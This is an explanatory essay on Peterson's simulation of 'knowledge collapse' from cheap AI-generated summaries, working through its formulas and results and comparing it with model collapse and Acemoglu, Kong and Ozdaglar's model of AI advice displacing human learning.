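# Peterson's model of knowledge collapse from cheap AI-generated content

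## What the model assumes and how it works

Knowledge collapse is the progressive narrowing of what the people in a society know and consider worth finding out. The term comes from *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (2024), in which Andrew J. Peterson of the University of Poitiers builds a small computer simulation of how cheap AI-generated content could cause this narrowing.

Someone who wants to learn what is in a book can read it, or read a two-paragraph summary that an AI model writes in seconds. The summary takes less effort and is often good enough, but it leaves out most of what is odd, specialised or minor, because language models tend towards whatever is most common in the text they learned from. One person relying on summaries does little harm, but if nearly everyone relies on them, and later readers and writers build on what those people remember, the missing material can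 drop out of circulation even though the book is still available.

Peterson sets this against the view that cheaper access to information can only make people better off. That view is reasonable, since AI in the simulation only adds a cheaper option, and anyone who wants the expensive kind of knowledge can still buy it at the old price. If people choose sensibly, an extra option doesn't hurt the person who has it, so any harm has to come from how people's choices affect others.

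Peterson posted the paper as a preprint on 4 April 2024. A revision on 22 April added a way to measure how varied AI models' answers are. The journal version, *AI and the problem of knowledge collapse* (2025), appeared online in *AI & Society* on 19 January 2025 and later in the June issue. Peterson also released the simulation's Python code as *knowledge-collapse* (2025).

### Knowledge collapse and model collapse

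Peterson informally defines knowledge collapse as a progressive narrowing of "the set of information available to humans", along with a matching narrowing in how available and useful people believe different kinds of information to be. These beliefs matter because nobody will use a document in an archive that everyone thinks is too hard to visit. The definition also allows the narrowing to happen "over technological representations", which is obscure. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026), a paper on the sameness of AI output, quotes the phrase as "across technological iterations", which is clearer. In that wording, the narrowing can happen from one generation of tools to the next as well as from one decade to the next.

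An appendix distinguishes several bodies of knowledge. Broad historical knowledge is everything human communities once shared and passed on. Available current knowledge is what living people could still access. The ancient Roman recipe for concrete is historical knowledge that is no longer available. Working knowledge is what comes to people's minds. In Peterson's example, a team of biologists with the internet could compile an enormous list of animal species, while a survey that gave everyone on earth a day to name as many as possible would produce a much shorter list with many repeats. A doctor wondering which animal a new pathogen came from will probably start from the shorter list. The epistemic horizon is whatever a community considers both possible to know and worth knowing.

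In these terms, knowledge collapse is the shrinking of working knowledge and of the epistemic horizon relative to the historical whole. Technology can push either way: Peterson notes that digitising an archive puts obscure sources within more people's reach. (The appendix also contains a formal definition, in which a variance falls to zero, that fits the simulation poorly.)

The term "knowledge collapse" echoes "model collapse", which Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) define in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* as a degenerative process in which the output of one generation of AI models pollutes the training data of the next. Early on, a model loses information about rare cases. Later, it converges on a distribution that bears little resemblance to the original data, often with far less variety. Peterson worked from a 2023 preprint of that research.

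Researchers have since argued about how likely model collapse is in practice. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of model collapse across 28 papers and concluded that several prominent scenarios are readily avoidable. Many alarming results assume that developers delete all their data after each round and train the next model only on the previous one's output. Schaeffer and colleagues consider this unrealistic, but they thought the threat to rare data was real. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes collapse as inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, and a high enough share of real data as critical for stability.

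Solving model collapse would not by itself solve the problem Peterson describes, because the AI source in the basic simulation never retrains and its output is narrow from the first round. The more important difference between the two problems is that people can choose what to read, whereas an AI model cannot choose its training data. The simulation mostly tests whether that freedom is enough to prevent knowledge collapse.

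### Distributions, tails and the distance between them

Peterson represents everything there is to know as a bell-shaped probability distribution over a line. Each point on the line stands for a piece of knowledge, and the height of the curve shows how much knowledge lies near that point. A random draw usually lands near the middle, which holds the textbook account and the famous names. Occasionally it lands in the tails, the thin ends of the curve, which hold rare, specialised and eccentric knowledge.

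The standard deviation is the usual measure of a distribution's width. In a normal distribution, about 68% of draws land within one standard deviation of the average and about 95% within two. The model represents all there is to know with a "true distribution", a Student's t-distribution with 10 degrees of freedom. It resembles the normal distribution but has somewhat heavier tails. Roughly 0.7% of its draws land more than three standard deviations from the average, compared with 0.3% for the normal distribution.

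Peterson calls this setup "simply a metaphor" and does not claim that truth lies along a line. Peterson uses the curve because it has a large centre and long tails, and because its mathematics is well understood.

A second curve, the public distribution, represents what the community currently believes. The simulation needs a single number for how far the public distribution is from the true one, and uses the Hellinger distance:

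$$H(p,q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\int \left(\sqrt{p(x)}-\sqrt{q(x)}\right)^2 dx}$$

The calculation takes the square root of both curves at each point, squares the difference between the roots, adds up these squares along the whole line, takes the square root of the total and divides it by √2. The result is 0 for identical curves and 1 for curves with no overlap.

An invented example with three bins instead of a continuous curve illustrates the scale. If 20% of knowledge lies in the left tail, 60% in the centre and 20% in the right tail, but the public's picture is 5%, 90% and 5%, the Hellinger distance is about 0.26. If the public forgets both tails entirely, the distance rises to about 0.47. Because the formula uses square roots, the near-disappearance of something rare counts for more than an equally large change in something common, which suits a model about tails. Peterson chose this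 measure for more technical reasons. The distance is the same in both directions, and it satisfies the triangle inequality (going from one curve to another by way of a third is never shorter than going directly). These properties matter because people's rewards in the model are differences between distances.

### One round of the simulation

The community has 25 people, and a run lasts 100 rounds. Each person has a type, a number that multiplies the return that person expects from learning something. The types come from a lognormal distribution with μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, which means that their logarithms follow a normal curve with that average and that standard deviation. Types are therefore always positive, with a median of about 2.72, and roughly two thirds of them lie between 1.65 and 4.48. Peterson leaves their meaning open. A high type could be an optimist about the returns from innovation,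 or someone with more ability or appetite for it. (The model treats learning and innovating as the same activity.)

In each round, every person chooses a full sample, an AI sample or nothing. A full sample is one random draw from the whole true distribution, at full price, and corresponds to reading the book or working through the archive. An AI sample is one random draw from the same distribution with both ends cut off. The truncation limit sets the cutoffs, measured in standard deviations from the average. The default limit is 0.75, so AI samples come only from about the middle 58% of the distribution. The price of an AI sample is the full price times the discount factor, so a factor of 0.8 makes it 20% cheaper.

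AI samples in this model are all drawn from the true distribution, but they cannot come from some parts of it. Peterson leaves out false samples deliberately, suspecting that hallucination, meaning fiction presented as fact, may be the lesser problem, since people can often catch a false statement about something concrete. If someone asks an AI what causes inflation and gets the answer "monetary policy", nothing in the answer is made up, but it leaves out the other schools of economic thought.

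Everyone's samples then go into the public distribution, which the simulation re-estimates from the 100 most recent ones. The method is kernel density estimation, a standard way to turn scattered points into a smooth curve. It places a small bump on the line at each sample and averages the bumps:

$$\hat{p}(x) = \frac{1}{100\,h}\sum_{i=1}^{100} K\!\left(\frac{x-x_i}{h}\right)$$

Here $x_i$ is the position of a sample, $K$ is the shape of the bump and $h$ is its width. The curve is high where many samples fall close together, because their bumps add up, and nearly zero where there are no samples. If all 25 people buy a sample each round, four rounds replace the entire stock of 100, so tail knowledge survives only if people keep finding it again. Peterson reports that changing the stock size has a trivial effect, although larger values can distort public knowledge.

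Next come the rewards. A person's payoff, which Peterson calls innovation, is the distance by which the new sample moves the public distribution towards the true one:

$$I = H(p_{\text{public before}},\, p_{\text{true}}) - H(p_{\text{public after}},\, p_{\text{true}})$$

In the paper's example, the public distribution starts at a distance of 0.5 from the truth and a new sample brings it to 0.4, for a gain of 0.1. A single sample among a hundred would normally reduce the distance by much less. The payoff can also be negative, when a sample falls where the public distribution already assigns too much probability. Peterson compares this to a patent, which rewards the inventor to the extent that the idea is new and in exchange makes the idea public.

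Nobody in the community can see the true distribution, and nobody knows in advance where a sample will land. People only see what full samples and AI samples earned in earlier rounds, and they all see the same record. From that record they keep two running estimates, one for the value of each kind of sample, and after each round they move both towards the latest results:

$$\hat{v}_t = \hat{v}_{t-1} + \eta\,(I_{t-1} - \hat{v}_{t-1})$$

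The learning rate η sets how far an estimate moves toward the latest observed payoff. With the default of 0.05, an estimate of 0.010 followed by an observed payoff of 0.020 becomes 0.0105. As printed in the preprint, the formula subtracts the observed payoff from the estimate, which would move estimates away from what people had just observed. This is presumably a slip, since the surrounding text describes people learning from experience.

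### A worked choice

The preprint doesn't give an explicit decision rule or the cost of a full sample. In the simplest rule that fits its notation, each person multiplies their type by the estimated value of each kind of sample, subtracts its cost, and picks the option with the higher result, or neither if both are negative. This rule is inferred from the notation, not taken from the code.

The numbers in this example are invented. A person of type 2.72 estimates that a full sample is worth 0.010 and an AI sample is worth 0.006. A full sample costs 0.02.

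| Option | Expected return | Cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sample | 2.72 × 0.010 = 0.0272 | 0.0200 | 0.0072 |
| AI sample, discount factor 0.8 | 2.72 × 0.006 = 0.0163 | 0.0160 | 0.0003 |
| AI sample, discount factor 0.4 | 2.72 × 0.006 = 0.0163 | 0.0080 | 0.0083 |

At a discount factor of 0.8, the full sample is the better choice by a wide margin. At 0.4, the AI sample is better, and the switch comes at about 0.46. The person's opinion of AI samples stays the same, and they switch only because the price has fallen.

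Applying the same invented numbers to the whole range of types shows who changes what they buy as the factor falls. With the factor at 0.8, everyone whose type is above 2 buys a full sample (about 18 of the 25 people, on average), and the rest buy nothing. Nobody buys AI samples. With the factor at 0.4, only people whose type is above 3 buy full samples (10 or 11 people), and another 12 or 13 buy AI samples. About five of those AI buyers bought nothing when the factor was 0.8, and the other eight or so bought full samples.

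### Why private choices affect everyone

A buyer's payoff depends on whether the sample moved the public distribution towards the truth, but the public distribution includes every sample, whether or not it helped. Peterson justifies this by pointing to the public's limited attention. An inventor finds out whether a particular patent earned anything, while the public faces too many claims to evaluate each one, and a consensus forms from all of them combined.

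The eight people in the example who switched to AI samples each save money and choose correctly by their own standards, but their choices harm others. Their samples all land near the centre and make the public curve taller there. Because the public distribution holds only the latest 100 samples, each new one also replaces an old one, which may have been one of the few from the tails. The buyer bears almost none of that loss. Economists call harm that a choice imposes on other people a negative externality. Full samples tend to have the opposite effect, because a rare find improves the public distribution for everyone. The five newcomers are a less obvious case, because they add to the number of people learning, but their samples crowd the centre too.

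In principle, the community could correct for the missing ends of the curve. If people knew that their samples came from a truncated curve, they could reconstruct the full one with a standard procedure, the expectation-maximisation algorithm. Peterson concedes this but replies that the process is metaphorical, and that no real method exists for recovering source knowledge from AI-generated content. That seems right for content, because a reader can know that a summary leaves things out and still be unable to work out what they were without opening the book.

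### Self-correction

Peterson nonetheless expects the community to correct itself to some extent, because neglected knowledge becomes more rewarding. Once the tails of the public distribution have thinned, a full sample that lands there closes a larger gap and so earns more. Others see the payoff and raise their estimate of what full samples are worth, and some of them return to full samples. As the tails refill, the extra reward shrinks.

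This could fail in three ways. People may update too slowly, which is why the learning rate matters so much in the model. AI may be so cheap that even a large reward for tail knowledge doesn't cover the difference in price. Or nobody may be buying full samples, which would leave no fresh payoffs for others to notice.

### Generational turnover

In some versions of the model, a new generation takes over after a fixed number of rounds (10 by default) and treats the current public distribution as representative of everything there is to know. Its members then draw from a curve with the same width as that distribution. If this curve is narrower than the original, the truncation limit for AI samples shrinks in proportion.

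The losses can then compound over generations. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each generation leaves a public distribution 80% as wide as the one before. AI samples that first reached 0.75 of the original standard deviation from the average would reach 0.60 after one generation and 0.48 after two. Full samples also narrow, which weakens self-correction because people are less likely to draw from the lost tails and discover that anything valuable was there.

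Peterson interprets these generations in two ways. In one, they are generations of people, as in economic models where young and old overlap. Newcomers inherit their predecessors' epistemic horizon. They might reasonably assume that earlier people would have pursued any kind of knowledge that was valuable, and so take the absence of a kind of knowledge as evidence that it is worth little. Peterson's historical example is Aristarchus of Samos, who put the sun at the centre in the third century BCE. Later ages might have reconsidered the idea more readily if they had not neglected his works.

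In the other interpretation, the generations are layers of AI systems. For example, a user reads an AI-generated summary of an AI-written research article, which draws on Wikipedia articles that people edited with AI. A little information is lost at each layer, as in the game of telephone, and the whole sequence could happen very quickly.

The human reading requires us to assume that even diligent researchers cannot find anything their predecessors did not think worth knowing, although the archives are still open. The AI reading easily explains why AI samples would narrow from layer to layer. But the simulation narrows human samples along with them, and it is harder to see why a person who goes back to the original book would find less in it than before.

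## What the simulations found and which assumptions the results depend on

### The default run

Peterson's default run includes turnover every 10 rounds, along with a truncation limit of 0.75 and a learning rate of 0.05. After nine generations, the public distribution is this far from the true one:

| Price of an AI sample | Hellinger distance from the truth |
|---|---|
| Same as a full sample | 0.09 |
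| 20% cheaper | 0.22 |
| 50% cheaper | 0.40 |

An article on the technology site HackerNoon describes the first row as a "no-AI baseline", which is slightly wrong. AI is available in that run, but it costs as much as non-AI samples, so people buy only enough AI samples to learn that they are worth less. A run without AI would probably give similar results.

According to Peterson's summary of the table, public knowledge ends up 2.3 times further from the truth with the smaller discount and 3.2 times further with the larger one. The distances in the table give ratios of 2.4 and 4.4. Rounding can explain the first difference, since the unrounded ratio could be between about 2.3 and 2.6, but not the second, where the lowest possible ratio is about 4.2. A ratio of 3.2 would require a distance of about 0.29 instead of 0.40, or a baseline of about 0.125 instead of 0.09, so at least one of the preprint's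 numbers is wrong. Both versions of the preprint have the same figures. The journal abstract includes only the 2.3 figure, which is safer to quote.

The baseline distance of 0.09 also seems inconsistent with the charts, which plot the distance after 100 rounds. Some of the plotted runs have no discount, yet the lowest label on the distance axis is 0.15 in one chart and 0.2 in the others. If the default run ended at 0.09, its point should be well below those labels. In all the charts, cheaper AI leaves the public further from the truth, but the exact multiples don't deserve much weight.

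### What makes the damage larger or smaller

Peterson varied the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.1. Communities that learn slowly end up further from the truth, while fast learning can make up for a large discount. When the discount is small, even slow learning does little harm. At the lowest rate, people hardly learn. If payoffs stayed constant, their estimates would move only about 10% of the way to the actual payoffs in 100 rounds, compared with 40% in 10 rounds at the default rate and 65% in 10 rounds at 0.1.

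This result also suggests that the wrong sign in the printed updating rule is a misprint and not a fault in the simulation. If the simulation had used that sign, a higher learning rate would have made people's estimates worse faster, and the public would probably not have ended up closer to the truth.

The results depend heavily on the truncation limit. When AI covers everything within two standard deviations of the average, leaving out only very rare material, the effect is minimal. At a limit of 0.25, where AI gives only the most obvious view of a subject, the effect is large, though a small discount moderates it.

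Peterson reports that without generational turnover, the tails at worst thin beyond the truncation limit, after which the distribution is stable and "does not 'collapse'". Adding turnover makes the distance jump, but whether a new generation arrives every 3, 5, 10 or 20 rounds makes no significant difference.

The width of the tails matters less than these other settings. Peterson compared the default curve, which has 10 degrees of freedom, with one with much wider tails (3 degrees) and a nearly normal one (9999 degrees). Wider tails led to a greater distance, mainly when AI cost less than 70% of the full price. The nearly normal curve gave results much like the default.

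### Working out the loss by hand

A simplified version of the model shows why turnover matters so much. Suppose there is no turnover, smoothing or random noise, and a fixed share $a$ of all samples comes from AI. Let $P$ be the share of the true distribution that AI can reach, which is 0.58 at the default limit.

AI samples squeeze all their weight into the central region, so the public curve there is the true curve multiplied by $1 - a + a/P$. Outside it, only full samples contribute, and the public curve is the true curve multiplied by $1 - a$. The Hellinger distance is then

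$$H = \sqrt{1-B}, \qquad B = P\sqrt{1-a+\frac{a}{P}} + (1-P)\sqrt{1-a}$$

where $B$ measures how much the two curves overlap. If half of all samples come from AI, the distance is 0.16. At 80% it is 0.29, and if nobody ever takes a full sample it is 0.49.

That last number is the maximum distance, however cheap AI becomes and however long the simulation runs, because AI samples still cover the centre accurately. This fits Peterson's finding that the distribution is stable without turnover. The truncation limit matters because it affects this maximum, which is only 0.16 when the limit is 2 but 0.73 when the limit is 0.25.

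(The same formula makes the result for wide tails a bit puzzling. With 3 degrees of freedom, about 72% of the distribution lies within 0.75 standard deviations of the average, so the ceiling should be lower, at about 0.39. Peterson found more damage with wider tails, and described this as expected, so some other part of the simulation must outweigh this effect.)

Generational turnover removes the ceiling. In a simplified case with a normal curve, where half the samples again come from AI, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the AI samples is only about 17% of that of full samples. Mixing the two equally leaves about 59% of the original variance, so the standard deviation falls to about 0.77 of its original value. Each later generation starts from the narrower curve and shrinks the standard deviation by the same factor. It is 45% of the original after three generations and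 9% after nine, when the distance from the truth is about 0.76.

Without turnover, AI would have to supply about 96% of all samples to produce a distance of 0.40, but with turnover, a steady share of about 22% produces the same distance in nine generations. These calculations illustrate the mechanism and do not reproduce Peterson's figures. In the simulation, people change their choices as payoffs change, and the smoothing makes the public curve slightly wider than the samples it is based on.

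Some narrowing can happen without any AI. *tail collapse*, a page on Gwern Branwen's website, explains that if someone draws samples from a normal curve, fits a new curve to them and keeps repeating this with each new curve, the standard deviation gradually decays to zero. With 100 samples per generation, it typically falls by only about half a percent each time, so over nine generations cheap AI would cause most of the narrowing.

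Peterson found no significant difference between communities with a new generation every 3 rounds and those with one every 20. If losses compounded without limit, the difference should be large. The first community would go through about 33 turnovers in a run and the second four or five, so if each generation kept 0.77 of the previous one's spread, the first would end with almost none and the second with about a third. Part of the reason may be that 25 people produce at most 75 samples in 3 rounds, so some of the old stock survives each turnover. That effect seems too small to offset so many extra turnovers, so something else is presumably limiting the narrowing, perhaps the smoothing or the rising reward for rare knowledge.

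This makes the appendix's formal definition awkward, since it requires the variance to fall to zero. The main text defines collapse more loosely, as a "large and increasing distance" between the public and true distributions that comes from vanishing tails. The simulations mostly report the distance after 100 rounds, which cannot show whether it is still increasing or whether the variance is heading for zero. They do establish that cheap AI can leave a community with much narrower knowledge than it would otherwise have had, which is worrying but falls short of the formal definition.

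### How reasonable are the assumptions?

The results depend heavily on turnover, so it matters whether newcomers really lose knowledge that earlier people had. The best argument that they do is that people can't tell whether the tails of their knowledge are accurate or too thin unless an unexpected event shows them that their picture was too narrow. Peterson also points to actual losses, such as the useful technologies that disappeared among the Tasmanians.

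The simulated collapse depends on newcomers losing all access to the original curve. Suppose that in the half-AI example, one sample in ten always comes from that curve because a few historians keep going back to the archive. The spread then stops falling at about 44% of its original value, so some of it is still lost, but there is no collapse in the formal sense.

Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, found a similar pattern in language models. Le trained simple models on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* and then trained each new model on text from the one before. After 12 generations with no fresh text, the training text contained 20% as many of the rarer words as at the start. When 10% of each generation's text came fresh from the book, the figure was 49%, although the fresh text by itself contained only 15%. The experiment used models rather than people, but repeated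 copying works in much the same way mathematically. However, the fresh text always came from the original book, which the turnover in Peterson's model rules out.

The rule that only the latest 100 samples count looks just as severe, since real societies have libraries. Peterson reports that the number hardly matters, which is believable because the distance in the hand calculation depends on the share of AI samples, not the size of the stock. A bigger stock takes longer to fill with AI samples but ends up equally distorted if the share stays the same.

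The rule doesn't distinguish between keeping something and using it. When Le kept all past text in the training data, every rare word survived, but the model still got worse at predicting human writing, by about as much as when half of each generation's text was fresh. Similarly, a library can preserve every book while most of what people read comes from summaries. Peterson would count that as a loss, which is fair because his definition is based on what people have in mind and consider worth knowing. But people can reverse this loss, unlike the loss of Roman concrete.

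A more serious problem is that AI in this model can never help anyone reach the tails, not even by lowering the price of a full sample. In reality, someone can use AI to translate an obscure text or find the right box in an archive. The invented prices from the previous section's example show how much this could matter. With a full sample at 0.020 and an AI sample at 0.008, 10 or 11 of the 25 people bought full samples. If AI halved both prices, the discount factor would still be 0.4, but about 22 people would buy full samples because the price difference would fall from 0.012 to 0.006. So the discount factor alone doesn't determine how many people buy full samples, and a technology that makes all research cheaper could improve public knowledge even if it makes summaries cheaper still.

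The case for this assumption is that AI is weakest where knowledge is rare. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a proposed law under which error rates rise steadily as a fact becomes less popular, without a matching fall in the model's confidence. People who ask about something obscure are also the least able to catch a mistake. This supports treating AI as a poor source of rare knowledge, but not assuming that it never provides any. *Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models* reports that newer models give more diverse answers than older ones, though less diverse than web search, and that letting them retrieve documents helps. In the simulation's terms, the truncation limit is moving outwards. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) argues that a different model of knowledge collapse assumes AI cannot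 create general knowledge, which is becoming hard to sustain. Peterson's simulation has a similar limitation, because its AI can never add anything that the true distribution does not already contain.

The results also depend on what the "true distribution" contains. Peterson explicitly includes beliefs whether or not they are true, and some of them contradict each other. A society that gave up a false fringe belief would therefore move away from the "truth" and score worse. For a question with one right answer, such as the value of π, the disappearance of other answers is progress. *Narrowing the Horizon* locates the danger in a few systems distributing knowledge to very many people, and likewise does not treat sameness in AI output as a problem in itself.

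The best reply is that nobody can reliably predict which unusual ideas will prove worthless. Peterson's example is the light bulb. Edison's team tried thousands of filament materials, and if bamboo had not come to mind, a practical bulb might have arrived later. This is a good reason to keep many candidates while a question is open, but a much weaker reason to want disproved ideas to keep their old share of public belief, which is what the distance measures. The model suits questions about how to live or what causes inflation better than settled ones.

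The model uses distance from the truth as a proxy for society's welfare, which leaves out the benefits of cheap AI. People who switch to summaries save money or time, and some learn something when they would otherwise have learned nothing. The HackerNoon article raises the possibility that wider access is still a net gain for innovation, even if it favours conventional ideas. Peterson doesn't calculate whether it is. The savings could easily be worth more than the lost variety if there is no generational turnover and the loss stays below a ceiling, but that is much less likely if losses compound over generations.

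### Peterson's conditions for avoiding harm

Peterson concludes that society can limit the harm to the extent that it meets three conditions. People have to know that unusual and specialised knowledge may be valuable, and keep looking for it. AI systems should not build on one another's output, and AI-generated content should represent the full range of knowledge as well as possible. The simulation gives some support to each condition, because the three correspond respectively to the learning rate, turnover and the truncation limit.

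Peterson recommends safeguards against complete reliance on AI, but not a ban, so that people keep looking for rare knowledge. He suggests that for every hundred people who read a one-paragraph summary of a book, somebody should read the book itself and report what the summary distorts. This would hardly help in the simulation, because a full sample counts for no more than any other. In the hand calculation, going from no readers to one in a hundred lowers the distance only from 0.49 to about 0.45. The proposal makes more sense if the other ninety-nine learn from the reader, as people are supposed to learn from reviewers and teachers, but the model doesn't include this kind of learning.

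Public funding is the more direct remedy for this kind of externality. Peterson suggests adding subsidies for tail knowledge to the model, and notes that governments arguably already provide these by supporting universities and the arts. The same reasoning applies to journalists who produce new information and whose income AI may threaten.

For the second condition, Peterson wants developers to avoid chains in which one AI system answers questions using another's summary. At a minimum, they would need to distinguish human-made data from AI-made data. Peterson also recommends preserving access to original texts, for instance through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers.

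Both proposals are harder to carry out than they sound. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a writer who asks ChatGPT for a list of the best films and then writes the article by hand. A detector would correctly classify the prose as human, but the AI model would have chosen the films. A system that retrieved the article would get an AI answer from what looks like an independent human source. Labels on text can't fully solve this, because preserving the tails depends on where the ideas came from.

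Meeting the third condition is mainly up to AI developers. Peterson warns that people may prefer simple, single answers, so training a model on human preferences could reward it for leaving out alternatives. Developers could seek out more varied training material, including texts in languages with few written sources, and monitor how varied the resulting answers are. They may instead collect whatever is cheapest, such as social media posts, which would leave out everyone who doesn't use social media. Peterson thinks schools should teach students to ask what range of possible answers an AI response represents, as well as whether it is true.

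## Other formal models of AI and shared knowledge

Since Peterson's paper appeared, economists have started using "knowledge collapse" for a different mechanism. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model a society where AI advice is so good that people stop learning, and so stop adding to shared knowledge. They do not cite Peterson, and they describe their work as, to the best of their knowledge, the first theoretical analysis of collective learning in the presence of AI agents. Peterson's preprint is almost two years older, although it contains simulations and no theorems.

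### Advice that replaces learning

In this model, a good decision needs both general and context-specific knowledge. General knowledge is shared, such as how a disease works or what a bond is. Context-specific knowledge concerns one person's case, such as a patient's symptoms or an investor's tolerance for risk, and is useless without general knowledge. For example, knowing all of a patient's symptoms doesn't enable a doctor to treat a disease that nobody understands.

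Learning produces both general knowledge and knowledge specific to the learner's own case. A software engineer who tracks down a rare bug gets a working system, and can also post the solution on a public forum, where it mostly helps other people. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that each person's contribution to general knowledge is too small to affect their own payoff. People therefore learn only to handle their own case, and an AI agent that advises them on that case removes much of their reason to learn.

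Formally, everyone predicts two numbers, one common to the whole community and one personal. A prediction succeeds if it falls within 1 of the truth. The stock of general knowledge, $X_t$, is the precision (one divided by the variance) of the public estimate of the common number:

$$X_{t+1} = \left[\Sigma^2 + \frac{1}{X_t + \lambda_G I e_t}\right]^{-1}$$

Here $e_t$ is each person's effort, $\lambda_G$ is the general knowledge that a unit of effort yields, and $I$ is the size of the group that pools what it learns. The common number drifts because markets, technologies and diseases change, and $\Sigma^2$ is the variance this adds each period. For example, with a stock of 2 and $\Sigma^2 = 0.1$, the community needs 0.5 of new precision per period to keep the stock at 2. If it produces only 0.25, the stock falls to 1.84.

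In the strictest version, where a decision pays off only if both predictions succeed, a person's expected payoff is

$$U = G(X)\,G(\sigma^{-2} + \lambda_I e + \tau_A) - \frac{e^{\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

$G$ is the chance that a prediction of a given precision succeeds. The precision of the personal prediction is the sum of what people know without effort ($\sigma^{-2}$), what they learn through effort ($\lambda_I e$) and what the AI's advice contributes ($\tau_A$). The last term is the cost of effort. Better advice reduces how much effort can improve the prediction. A smaller stock of general knowledge also discourages effort, because understanding your own case is less useful when the general picture is wrong.

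The table shows where such a society settles in the long run under invented parameter values (α = 2, Σ² = 0.25, I = 10 and the other constants equal to 1).

| Precision of AI advice | Effort | Common prediction right | Personal prediction right | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 0.171 | 83% | 72% | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0.075 | 76% | 85% | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.034 | 69% | 92% | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.008 | 53% | 97% | 0.51 |
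| 8 | 0.0004 | 28% | 99.7% | 0.28 |

The payoff peaks at a precision of about 1. By 4, people are worse off than they were without AI, even though the advice about their own case is excellent. Acemoglu and colleagues prove more generally that, under a mild condition on how much people already know about their own case, long-run welfare rises with accuracy up to some finite level and then falls. That level can be zero, in which case any AI advice does harm in the long run.

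### When general knowledge vanishes

General knowledge in the table shrinks but never reaches zero. Whether it can vanish at a finite level of accuracy depends on the elasticity of effort, ε = 1/(α − 1), which is the percentage by which effort falls when the reward for it falls by 1%. The critical value is 4. When the stock of general knowledge, $X$, is tiny, keeping it steady takes effort proportional to $X^2$, but the effort people choose is proportional to $X^{\varepsilon/2}$. At an elasticity of 6, halving the stock cuts the necessary effort to a quarter and the actual effort to an eighth, so the stock keeps shrinking. At an elasticity of 2, halving the stock only halves the actual effort, so the stock recovers.

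If the elasticity is above 4, the outcome depends on how accurate the AI is. Below a certain accuracy, the society can settle at either a high level of general knowledge or none, with a tipping point in between that rises as AI improves. Above that accuracy, general knowledge disappears however much the society starts with. The threshold of 4 depends on the details of the model. It would be 8 if halving effort cut a person's public contribution by only about 30% (a square-root relationship).

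Better pooling of what people learn always raises welfare, makes learning more worthwhile and lowers the tipping point. But it offers limited protection against improving AI, because for large groups the AI accuracy that triggers collapse grows only with the logarithm of the group's size. The best accuracy for welfare approaches a fraction 1/α of this collapse threshold. Acemoglu and colleagues take that as good news, since a planner would stay away from the threshold. But a threshold exists only when α is below 1.25, so this fraction is always more than 80%. I don't think that leaves a comfortable margin for a regulator, who would have to estimate both the best accuracy and the threshold.

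Their proposed policy is to deliberately make AI advice less accurate. Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary from the authors' research centre at MIT, describes a temporary moratorium on agentic AI followed by a permanent cap on accuracy, and calls this two-phase policy necessary. In the paper, the moratorium is unnecessary if the stock of general knowledge is already high enough. The paper also ranks policies by their average welfare over an infinite future, so a moratorium of any finite length does not reduce the calculated welfare.

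### Narrow AI and accurate AI

In Peterson's model, AI harms the community because its samples cover only part of the true distribution. If they covered all of it, they would be full samples at a lower price, and the problem would disappear. In Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar's model, AI does harm because it is good enough to stop people learning. Their AI has no bias to remove, so making it more representative would not solve the problem. It might help people pool general knowledge, but it would not restore their reason to learn.

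Peterson's model also differs in what is lost. Its community keeps the centre of its knowledge and loses the tails, whereas the newer model has no tails and a collapse destroys all knowledge, including the textbook account. Collapse in the newer model also requires a changing world. Without drift, the equation for the stock becomes $X_{t+1} = X_t + \lambda_G I e_t$, so the stock can never fall. In Peterson's basic model, the truth is fixed, and knowledge disappears because newer samples displace it.

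The most important disagreement between the models is whether the loss of knowledge corrects itself. Peterson expects neglected knowledge to become more rewarding, which draws people back to it. In the newer model, learning becomes less rewarding as general knowledge runs down, so people learn even less. Much of this difference comes from how people are rewarded in each model. Peterson's learners are rewarded for improving public knowledge, while learners in the newer model benefit only in their own case. Inventors and academics resemble the people in Peterson's model, and programmers who answer strangers' questions for free are closer to those in the newer one. Self-correction is therefore more plausible in fields that reward contributions to public knowledge.

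### Objections to the model

The literary scholar Hollis Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model consists of identical people who each live for one period. Real societies have overlapping generations, including older experts whose main work is to preserve and pass on what is known. Robbins takes the idea from evolutionary anthropology, which explains long human lives partly by the help grandmothers give their dependants. AI advice does not remove these experts' motive, because they do not work for the private reward it replaces. With even a few of them, some general knowledge would always flow in, so zero general knowledge would no longer be a steady state.

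That is mathematically correct, but a few such experts might only raise the stock from zero to a very small amount. If AI discourages young people from learning, there will also be fewer experienced older experts a generation later.

The people in Peterson's model differ in how much they expect to gain from learning, so the criticism about identical people does not apply to it. The criticism about generations does apply, because turnover in the model resets everyone's horizon at once. The historians in the earlier hand calculation, who have the same role as Robbins's grandmothers, prevented only the worst of the loss.

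Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, point out that nobody has measured the elasticity that collapse depends on. It probably varies widely between fields, because licensing, liability and reputation keep doctors and lawyers learning however good the AI is. They propose to estimate it by comparing people's public contributions before and after AI assistants reach different firms or teams.

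Such a study would be useful, but it would not settle whether the elasticity is above 4, because Kallel and El Louadi define elasticity as the response of effort to AI accuracy, while the theorem concerns the response of effort to its reward. In the table above, the theorem's elasticity is only 1, yet effort falls by more than half when advice of precision 1 arrives. A society could therefore see a sharp drop in learning after a rollout without being in danger of complete collapse, though the table also shows that it could still end up worse off. Peterson's simulation has the same weakness, because its learning rate, prices and spread of types are assumed, not estimated.

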